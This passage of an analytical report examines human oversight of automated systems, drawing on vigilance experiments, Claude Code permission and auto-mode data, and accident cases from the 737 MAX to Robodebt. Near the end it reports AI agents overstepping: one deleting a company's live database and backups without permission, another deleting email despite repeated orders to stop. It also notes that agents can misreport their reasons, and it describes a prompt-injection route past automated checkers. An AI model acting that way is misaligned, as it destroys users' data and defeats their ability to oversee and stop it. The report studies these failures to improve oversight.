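Here N is how long a system can run without attention, and I is how long the person spends on it each time. If a delivery vehicle drives for nine minutes and then needs one minute of remote help, one operator can handle at most ten vehicles. This assumes that the vehicles take turns, but in practice several may need help at once. The next table uses a standard queueing model in which driving and helping times vary randomly around the same averages.

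| Vehicles per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 5 minutes 18 seconds |

Going from five vehicles to ten makes the wait about four times as long. The operator also has to work out where each vehicle is and what is around it. If that adds 30 seconds to every call, the limit falls from ten vehicles to seven. Whether a wait is dangerous depends on whether the vehicle can stay in a safe state until the operator responds. A delivery robot can usually stop on the pavement for two minutes, but a drone with a low battery can't stay in the air.

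The calculation covers only systems that alert a supervisor when they need help. A supervisor must also notice faults that trigger no alert, and the laboratory evidence is mixed on whether people get worse at this over time. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment in which people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout. In a 1978 experiment by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 52 people monitored 16 targets on a simulated air traffic display for two hours and took longer to notice changes as the session went on. An employer should therefore look at how much supervisors miss overall, not only at whether they get worse.

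Supervising several AI agents at once may be harder than supervising several vehicles, because each agent produces so much to read. If an agent works for 30 minutes and a person needs another 30 to review the result properly, the fan-out is two, meaning one person can oversee two agents. If a faster agent does the same work in ten minutes, the fan-out falls to 1.3, so speeding up the agents reduces the number one person can oversee.

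People will probably review less thoroughly as they supervise more agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests. The research does not measure how many more errors a person misses with each additional agent.

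### Which aids have worked

Good evidence supports short interruptions, which require few resources. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Telling people how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decline, though staff at a welfare office seldom know enough to give such feedback.

Better alarms also help, although they cover only the faults their designers thought of. According to the National Academies chapter, people detect more signals when they can both see and hear them. In one experiment, making the sounds louder halfway through a session improved detection for the rest of it.

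Displays of what the automation is doing have a mixed record. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that these displays helped operators when the automation controlled individual components. It found no such benefit when the automation carried out procedures by itself, which is closer to what an AI agent does. The knee-scan experiment found that displays of uncertainty are also only a partial remedy.

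The case for periodic manual control is plausible but hard to test. Researchers have alternated manual and automated control within a session, with automation running for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Performance and situation awareness depended more on how much of the task the computer did than on the share of time it ran. But Bainbridge recommended manual practice mainly to preserve skills, and experiments of this kind can't measure whether it does so over several years.

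### From cockpits and cars to software

Takeover times are the least transferable of these results. A driver may have three seconds to take over, while a caseworker with two days to cancel an investigation can read the whole file first. Her difficulty is noticing which of hundreds of files needs reading, a problem closer to that of the radar operators.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, tested whether the vigilance decrement appears in this kind of work. They asked 180 people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, the screen showed four numbers for activity on four servers. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, with a lot of overlap, so people had to judge the four numbers together.

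Detection fell by about one percentage point between the first four minutes and the last four, which could be due to chance. Attention lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, but people also became better at estimating the average, which partly made up for the lapses. Earlier experiments with numbers and letters had given conflicting results, including some in which detection improved over time.

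This is encouraging for people who monitor software, but the task was much busier than most real monitoring. One screen in five showed an attack, about eight a minute, while the pointer in Mackworth's test jumped about once every 100 seconds. A security analyst may wait weeks for a real attack, and a 12-minute test is weak evidence of how well people monitor at the end of an eight-hour shift.

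## Field records of human oversight in use

Unlike most experiments, records from working systems cover months or years and involve real files, job seekers and defendants. Most of these records show whether a person accepted an output but not whether the output was right. The largest set concerns coding agents, AI agents that write software by reading files and running commands on a developer's computer.

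### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The AI company Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts in early 2026. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

Users can let an AI agent work without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

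Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method of oversight as they gain experience, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This amounts to moving from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but the interruption figures are weak evidence of careful monitoring. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users stepped in to supply missing context or corrections 32% of the time, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time, and because they already had enough help 7% of the time.

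The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have already wanted an independent agent when they signed up.

Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The drop makes sense, since approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but it means that people check least on the tasks that are hardest to get right.

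### What an approval rate can show

A user who pays perfect attention to every prompt could still approve 97% of them. If an agent sends 1,000 prompts and the user should refuse only ten, a user who judges every prompt correctly will approve 99%.

| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless actions refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
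| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have grown tired of the prompts, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, and takes this as a sign that they review plans more carefully than single commands. That may well be true, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject one only because they prefer a different approach.

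Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If the agent never asked about a command, nobody could have reviewed it before it ran, though some of these users may have been working in a sealed-off environment where little could go wrong.

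Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers about their habits with coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So a company cannot assume that developers who review code carefully are also careful when approving agent actions. A command can delete a database or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

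Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These findings are self-reported. Approving a harmless web search without close review is reasonable, but it is harder to defend for reading files that contain secrets, which 21% of all respondents said they often approved this way.

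Some prompts do not give even a careful user enough information to make an informed choice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt lacked necessary information, typically because it displayed a command but not its effect on the files. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, these users had causal power but no epistemic access. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

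Companies should also be careful about treating past approvals as evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that learns from these approvals to ask less often may therefore be responding partly to the user's fatigue.

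### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Testing whether people notice a bad request requires knowing which request is bad, so Anthropic used a planted one in a test it published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

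The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%) and approved it the other 910 times. Anthropic then compared their answers with those of auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as harmful or unauthorised. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
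|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5.2% of those it allowed. If people and auto mode failed independently, the two rates would be about equal. But the commands that got past auto mode were also harder for people to recognise, which is the same kind of overlap that Ghanem's formula describes.

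Testers also did worse as they answered more prompts. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This resembles the vigilance decrement, although the test can't show whether testers became less able to recognise danger or less willing to refuse.

It is hard to say how well the 13.6% figure applies to developers at work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real work might look harmless.

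More importantly, Anthropic did not report how often the testers or auto mode stopped harmless commands in this test. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it does not get its score by blocking nearly everything.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade each one for harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which a mistake is serious.

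From 14 August, auto mode was the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users or administrators had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

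Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It sells Claude Code, designed the comparison, and advertises that auto mode lets the agent run for hours and that customers who use that mode submit about 25% more code changes. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the drop from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from older research on monitoring.

### What outsiders found

The software developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a malicious tool before running the package's tests. Each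 step looks like ordinary work, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch such an attack.

An independent test in November produced much worse results than Anthropic's. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave routine maintenance tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted how often each product's automated checker approved actions the user had not authorised, and how often it blocked authorised ones.

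| Product | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The numbers for Claude Code are small, and when the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, its checker approved 10 and then 16.

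The two tests measured different things. Anthropic's testers and auto mode faced obviously dangerous commands. In the independent test, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions were wrong only because they broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well. The benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention this limit.

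It seems harsh to call these failures of judgement, since the checker had no way to know the rule. When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 3% or fewer of the authorised ones. Switching to a stronger model did not improve the results as much.

These unstated limits are the best argument for keeping the user involved. A developer usually knows which files belong to a colleague, and a caseworker who tells an agent to "close the old cases" knows she means only her own. Yang and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how many would have noticed the colleague's files in the prompt. If they paid as little attention as Anthropic's testers did, knowing the limits would not have helped much.

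Anthropic had already found a related weakness in an earlier version of auto mode, whose checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The later test suggests that few people review that carefully, but an organisation that has such reviewers could weaken its oversight by replacing them with auto mode.

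### Judges who returned to their old habits

Overseers can also come to follow a system's advice less over time. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial and on what terms. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examines what changed, using records of more than one million criminal cases.

In the months after the requirement began, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson describes judges returning to their previous habits. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that many judges in Kentucky and Virginia ignored the recommendations that came with risk scores.

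The overall release rate rose by much less than 13 points, because some of the defendants released without bail would otherwise have paid bail and gone free anyway.

An evaluation in the first year would have badly overstated the score's lasting influence, and a controlled trial lasting an afternoon could not have detected the decline in that influence. The legal test in the SCHUFA case depends on how strongly a decision-maker draws on a score, so its result for the same score and the same judges could change within five years.

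It is much harder to establish whether the judges were right to drift back. Missed court dates and crime before trial both increased along with releases, so the judges may have had good reasons for caution. They may also have jailed people who would have returned for trial and committed no crime. A court can record whether a released defendant returns for trial, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the data never show when a judge was wrong to override a recommendation to release.

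Stevenson also found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differences in regional trends. Both supporters and critics of risk scores had expected the scores to have larger effects than they did when judges used them.

### Recruiters who made a candidate list fairer

The recruitment records are more encouraging. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them 100 candidate recommendations, which they can use or ignore. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex.

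They measured fairness between women and men with the ratio

(share of available women selected) / (share of available men selected)

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment in this sense. A ratio of 0.8 means that if recruiters contact 10 of every 1,000 available men, they contact 8 of every 1,000 available women.

| Candidates | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, had recruiters contacted them all | 0.70 |
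| People contacted by recruiters who ignored the AI's list | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who looked at the AI's list | 0.85 |
| – of these, people from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – of these, people from the recruiters' own later searches | 0.88 |

The records do not quite support Kaya and Bogers' conclusion that the combination of people and AI is "more than the sum of its parts". Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry. The ratio varies between occupations, from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. The 0.85 could be higher than the 0.81 simply because recruiters used the list for different kinds of jobs.

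A comparison within the same vacancies avoids that problem. Where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio was 0.71 among its top recommendations and 0.79 among the people they contacted from it. The recruiters therefore made the AI's selection fairer, though women were still under-represented. The ratio also rose at each stage, from the candidates recruiters only saw to those they clicked on and those they contacted.

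These results contrast with the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which professional reviewers did not prevent a discriminatory system from affecting decisions. Jobindex's recruiters had more options than those reviewers. They viewed about 106 CVs for a typical vacancy and could search for candidates the AI had missed. Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender in the search results, which makes it harder to discriminate, deliberately or not. The records cannot show which of these differences mattered.

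The records also do not show whether the recruiters chose the best candidates, because Jobindex does not learn whom employers hire. It does know how many of the people contacted responded positively, and this was, if anything, slightly higher for fairer lists. That is some evidence that making the lists fairer did not make the candidates less suitable, but a candidate's interest in a job is a weak indicator of how well they would do it.

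### Colonoscopies without AI

Medical records can come closer to showing whether work was done correctly, because a doctor who finds a growth during a colonoscopy can have a laboratory examine it. Budzyń and colleagues used such records in a Polish study. When working without AI, doctors found growths in fewer patients in the three months after their centres introduced it than in the three months before.

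This fall in detection could reflect lost skill or a different mix of patients, but there are other possible explanations. A busier schedule would also lower detection, since doctors who hurry see less. The doctors may also have become less attentive without becoming less able. Someone who is used to a machine marking suspicious spots might search less actively when it is off, and could recover within days of being told about it.

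Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it is long enough to change a habit. The difference matters to hospitals because a reminder or a few sessions without AI might correct a habit, while lost skill would require regular practice. To tell the two apart, researchers could randomly assign procedures to AI or no AI for a year or more, and test the same doctors on recorded examinations before and after.

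## Accident investigations and public inquiries

Field records seldom show whether an overseer's decision was right. After a fatal crash or a public scandal, investigators can often find out by reading flight recorders, questioning witnesses and reconstructing events second by second. They can also examine what designers, trainers and managers decided years earlier.

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

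The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit further forward, which tends to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that moves the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down when the aircraft meets the air at too steep an angle. A vane on each side of the nose measures this angle, but the original MCAS used only one vane on each flight.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, pushed the nose down. The captain brought it up again with the switches on his control column, and about five seconds after he let go, MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

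The pilots felt the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and saw that the speed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Nothing on the displays mentioned MCAS, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. In its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) traced the loss of control to the combination of a faulty sensor and an automatic system that Boeing had not disclosed and that had no other source of data. Boeing had designed an alert for disagreement between the two vanes, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

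The pilots could override MCAS with two switches between their seats, which cut the electric power that moves the stabiliser. Boeing expected any crew to use them if the stabiliser moved by itself. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and did not consider repeated false activations. The Lion Air pilots took longer than three seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who reacted in three seconds would have had about 0.8 degrees to correct, compared with about 2.4 degrees after nine seconds.

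After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines which switches to use. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew got the same kind of false reading and used those switches, but the aircraft was already flying too fast for the pilots to turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser manually. They apparently switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. American and French investigators later criticised the Ethiopian report for paying too little attention to the crew's actions, including leaving the engines at take-off power. Even so, Boeing's recommended override worked only if the crew used it before the aircraft was going too fast.

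The EDPS cites these crashes as an example of the mistaken belief that people and machines naturally complement each other, and blames them partly on "overreliance on automation". The Lion Air pilots could not have relied on a system they had never heard of, and they fought the automation until the end. The phrase better describes Boeing, whose design relied on one sensor.

The crashes also show the limits of checking where data comes from. The faulty vane was a genuine part sending its own readings, so those readings would have passed a digital signature check. Comparing the two vanes' readings would have revealed the fault, but not which vane was wrong. Boeing's revised MCAS makes this comparison and stays off if the readings disagree.

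### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 miles per hour, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an automated driving system detected a woman 5.6 seconds before its vehicle hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported from the board's investigation that the system's design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system classified her first as a vehicle and then as other things. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements and began predicting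 her path from scratch.

Uber's system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, and even then it did not brake hard. The engineers had programmed a one-second pause to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. They had also ruled out emergency braking when a crash was already unavoidable and relied on the operator to brake instead, but the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

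The operator could have seen the woman through the windscreen, but was looking down towards a mobile phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. When the system first detected the woman, the car was about 113 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 45 miles per hour. An operator with the average takeover time from the driving studies, 2.72 seconds, would have travelled 55 metres before braking and perhaps another 30 while stopping. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. By the time the system recognised the emergency, the car was only about 24 metres from the point of impact and could not have stopped in time even with instant braking.

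The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its system was driving, without fully replacing them. It had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

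This ranking of causes is open to question, because the NTSB itself called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the effect is typical, Uber should have expected it, and a design that depended on constant attention was likely to fail with some operator eventually. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

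After the crash, Uber left the Volvo's safety systems on during tests. It told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Neither change required operators to pay closer attention.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

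The Tornado case has the more detailed public record. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a crew watching for Iraqi missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft a "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. They were following the rules for self-defence, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service (2004).

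The aircraft had not replied because its identification equipment was faulty, probably after a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted identification codes, but nobody had loaded these into the Patriot battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. The computer compared flight paths with those of anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. With a narrower list based on Iraq's weapons, it might not have classified a descending Tornado as a missile.

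The crew had the authority to hold fire, and waiting might have prevented the mistake. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Hawley (2007), a researcher at the Army's own laboratory, explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* how the Army got into this position. Operational tests had already revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the problem and crews' training did not cover it. The Army drilled crews in fixed routines and often put inexperienced people in key roles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003),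 officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

The Patriot's rate of firing on friendly aircraft looks very different when measured per engagement than per mission flown. American crews fired in 11 engagements, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 missions. There were more than 4,000 coalition missions for each of the nine enemy missiles that needed intercepting, so even very rare misclassifications could account for a large share of the targets.

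The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control. It acknowledged that the largely automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks, when a crew would have no time to question each target. More control would not have been enough for the crew that shot down the Tornado, because their screen would still have shown an incoming missile. They also needed information from outside the battery. According to the British inquiry, a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

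### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm much more slowly. It used simple rules rather than machine learning. It compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records. When the two did not match and the recipient gave no explanation, it often spread the annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging this over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. The tax record is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. The error comes from using an annual total to infer her income in particular fortnights.

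Staff had previously investigated such differences, asking employers for pay records if necessary. According to Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payments, the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and went through several versions until late 2019. In the main automated version, recipients had to explain the difference online, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reports that the department removed people from the process so that it could begin as many cases in a week as it usually had in a year. If a recipient did not respond, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the system could treat the silence as a reason to use the average, just as the Patriot computer had treated a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

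Many people recognised the error. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the department's head in writing in 2017 that the scheme was raising debts people did not owe. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunal members also rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued. Each ruling settled only one person's debt and left the averaging rule in place. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite them.

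The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. By then, the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The mothers of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the later inquiry.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. They include properly consulting frontline staff, giving people a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, publishing the rules so that experts can examine them, and giving a body the power to audit such systems. Most concern legal advice, record-keeping and the conduct of senior officials. That emphasis seems right, because better software would not have stopped managers who ignored the objections they received.

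Because Robodebt used no machine learning, a European equivalent would probably escape the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act, whose recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, since it covers automated decisions of any kind. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", because the coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them. But that rigidity also made the error easy to explain, since anyone who knew the averaging rule could work out by hand why the debt was wrong.

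### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

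Crane had authority over the agent but no chance to exercise that authority, because Railway's system did not ask for confirmation and he found out only after the data was gone. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab published on Railway's behalf, shows the command. It carried a valid access key, so it looked to Railway like a customer's request. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* concludes that an everyday key should not be able to delete anything and that backups should be kept on separate storage.

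Railway eventually restored the data from a copy that the agent could not reach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours and later extended the delay to more of them. Two days is enough time for most people to notice, understand and stop a mistake, which nobody could do in nine seconds.

Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed and acted without permission. That statement is weak evidence of what went wrong, because agents can misreport the reasons for their actions. The evidence about permissions and backups is stronger, but it comes from two companies with reputations to protect, and no independent body has investigated.

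An incident two months earlier shows that noticing a problem in time is not always enough to stop it. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to ask before acting on her email. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost this instruction when it condensed its earlier conversation to save space, and began trying to delete her messages. She saw this and repeatedly told it to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that she wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone," and had to run to the computer that hosted the agent, so she succeeded only because she was close enough to reach it.

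### The cases against the four conditions

Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight help separate these failures. The investigators did not use these categories, so the entries involve some judgement.

| Case | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX pilots | Partial: the switches worked, but manual control failed at high speed | Poor: false data and, on the first flight, no knowledge of MCAS | Strained by many alarms at once | Yes |
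| Tempe operator | Yes: brake and steering wheel | Available through the windscreen, but the alert came too late | No: looking at a phone | Doubtful |
| Patriot crew (Tornado) | Yes: they could hold fire | Poor: false symbol, missing codes and weak communications | Strained by one minute under apparent attack | Yes |
| Robodebt staff | Little: managers overruled objections | Good for those who understood averaging | Limited by workload | Mixed: some objected, while managers pursued savings |
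| PocketOS founder | None in nine seconds | None until afterwards | Not tested | Yes |

Epistemic access was poor in three of the five cases. The pilots, the Patriot crew and the caseworker who saw a false second job on file all received false information through the equipment they relied on to judge the situation. In Robodebt, by contrast, people had the knowledge but lacked the power to act on it, so improving caseworkers' screens would not address the problem.

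The table cannot show how often each weakness leads to harm. Investigators choose cases because something went badly wrong, and they seldom examine cases in which an overseer prevented an accident. If crews handled nine out of ten false alarms well, official reports would still mostly describe the one they mishandled. To learn whether poor information causes failures, researchers would also need to know how often overseers succeed despite it.

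### The flight before the Lion Air crash

One such success is on record because the same aircraft crashed the next day. On the evening of 28 October 2018, a different crew flew the Lion Air aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty vane, which engineers had just installed. The control column shook, the displays disagreed and MCAS pushed the nose down. These pilots had not heard of MCAS either. After several minutes they switched off power to the stabiliser, controlled it by hand and landed safely in Jakarta.

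The crew only had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving when it should not and know which switches would stop it, without finding the cause. They also had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who had no flying duties. The next morning's crew had only two people. Shortly before the crash, their captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to keep the nose up.

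Two crews flew the same aircraft with the same fault, which is close to a controlled comparison, but they differed in too many ways to establish which difference saved the first flight. The first crew also departed from good practice by continuing to Jakarta with the stall warning active instead of landing at the nearest suitable airport.

After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing displays but left out the shaking column and the use of the switches. KNKT found that this incomplete log entry kept engineers from correcting the fault. They worked on the symptoms in the log and released the aircraft. The next crew took off without knowing what had happened or how the previous crew had dealt with it.

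## Security threats to human oversight itself

Broken sensors, missing codes and an incomplete log entry misled people in these accidents. An attacker could cause similar failures on purpose. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that adding human oversight to an AI system adds to its attack surface, the set of points where someone could break in or cause disruption. They work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg. Two of them also worked with Sterz and colleagues on the four conditions for effective oversight.

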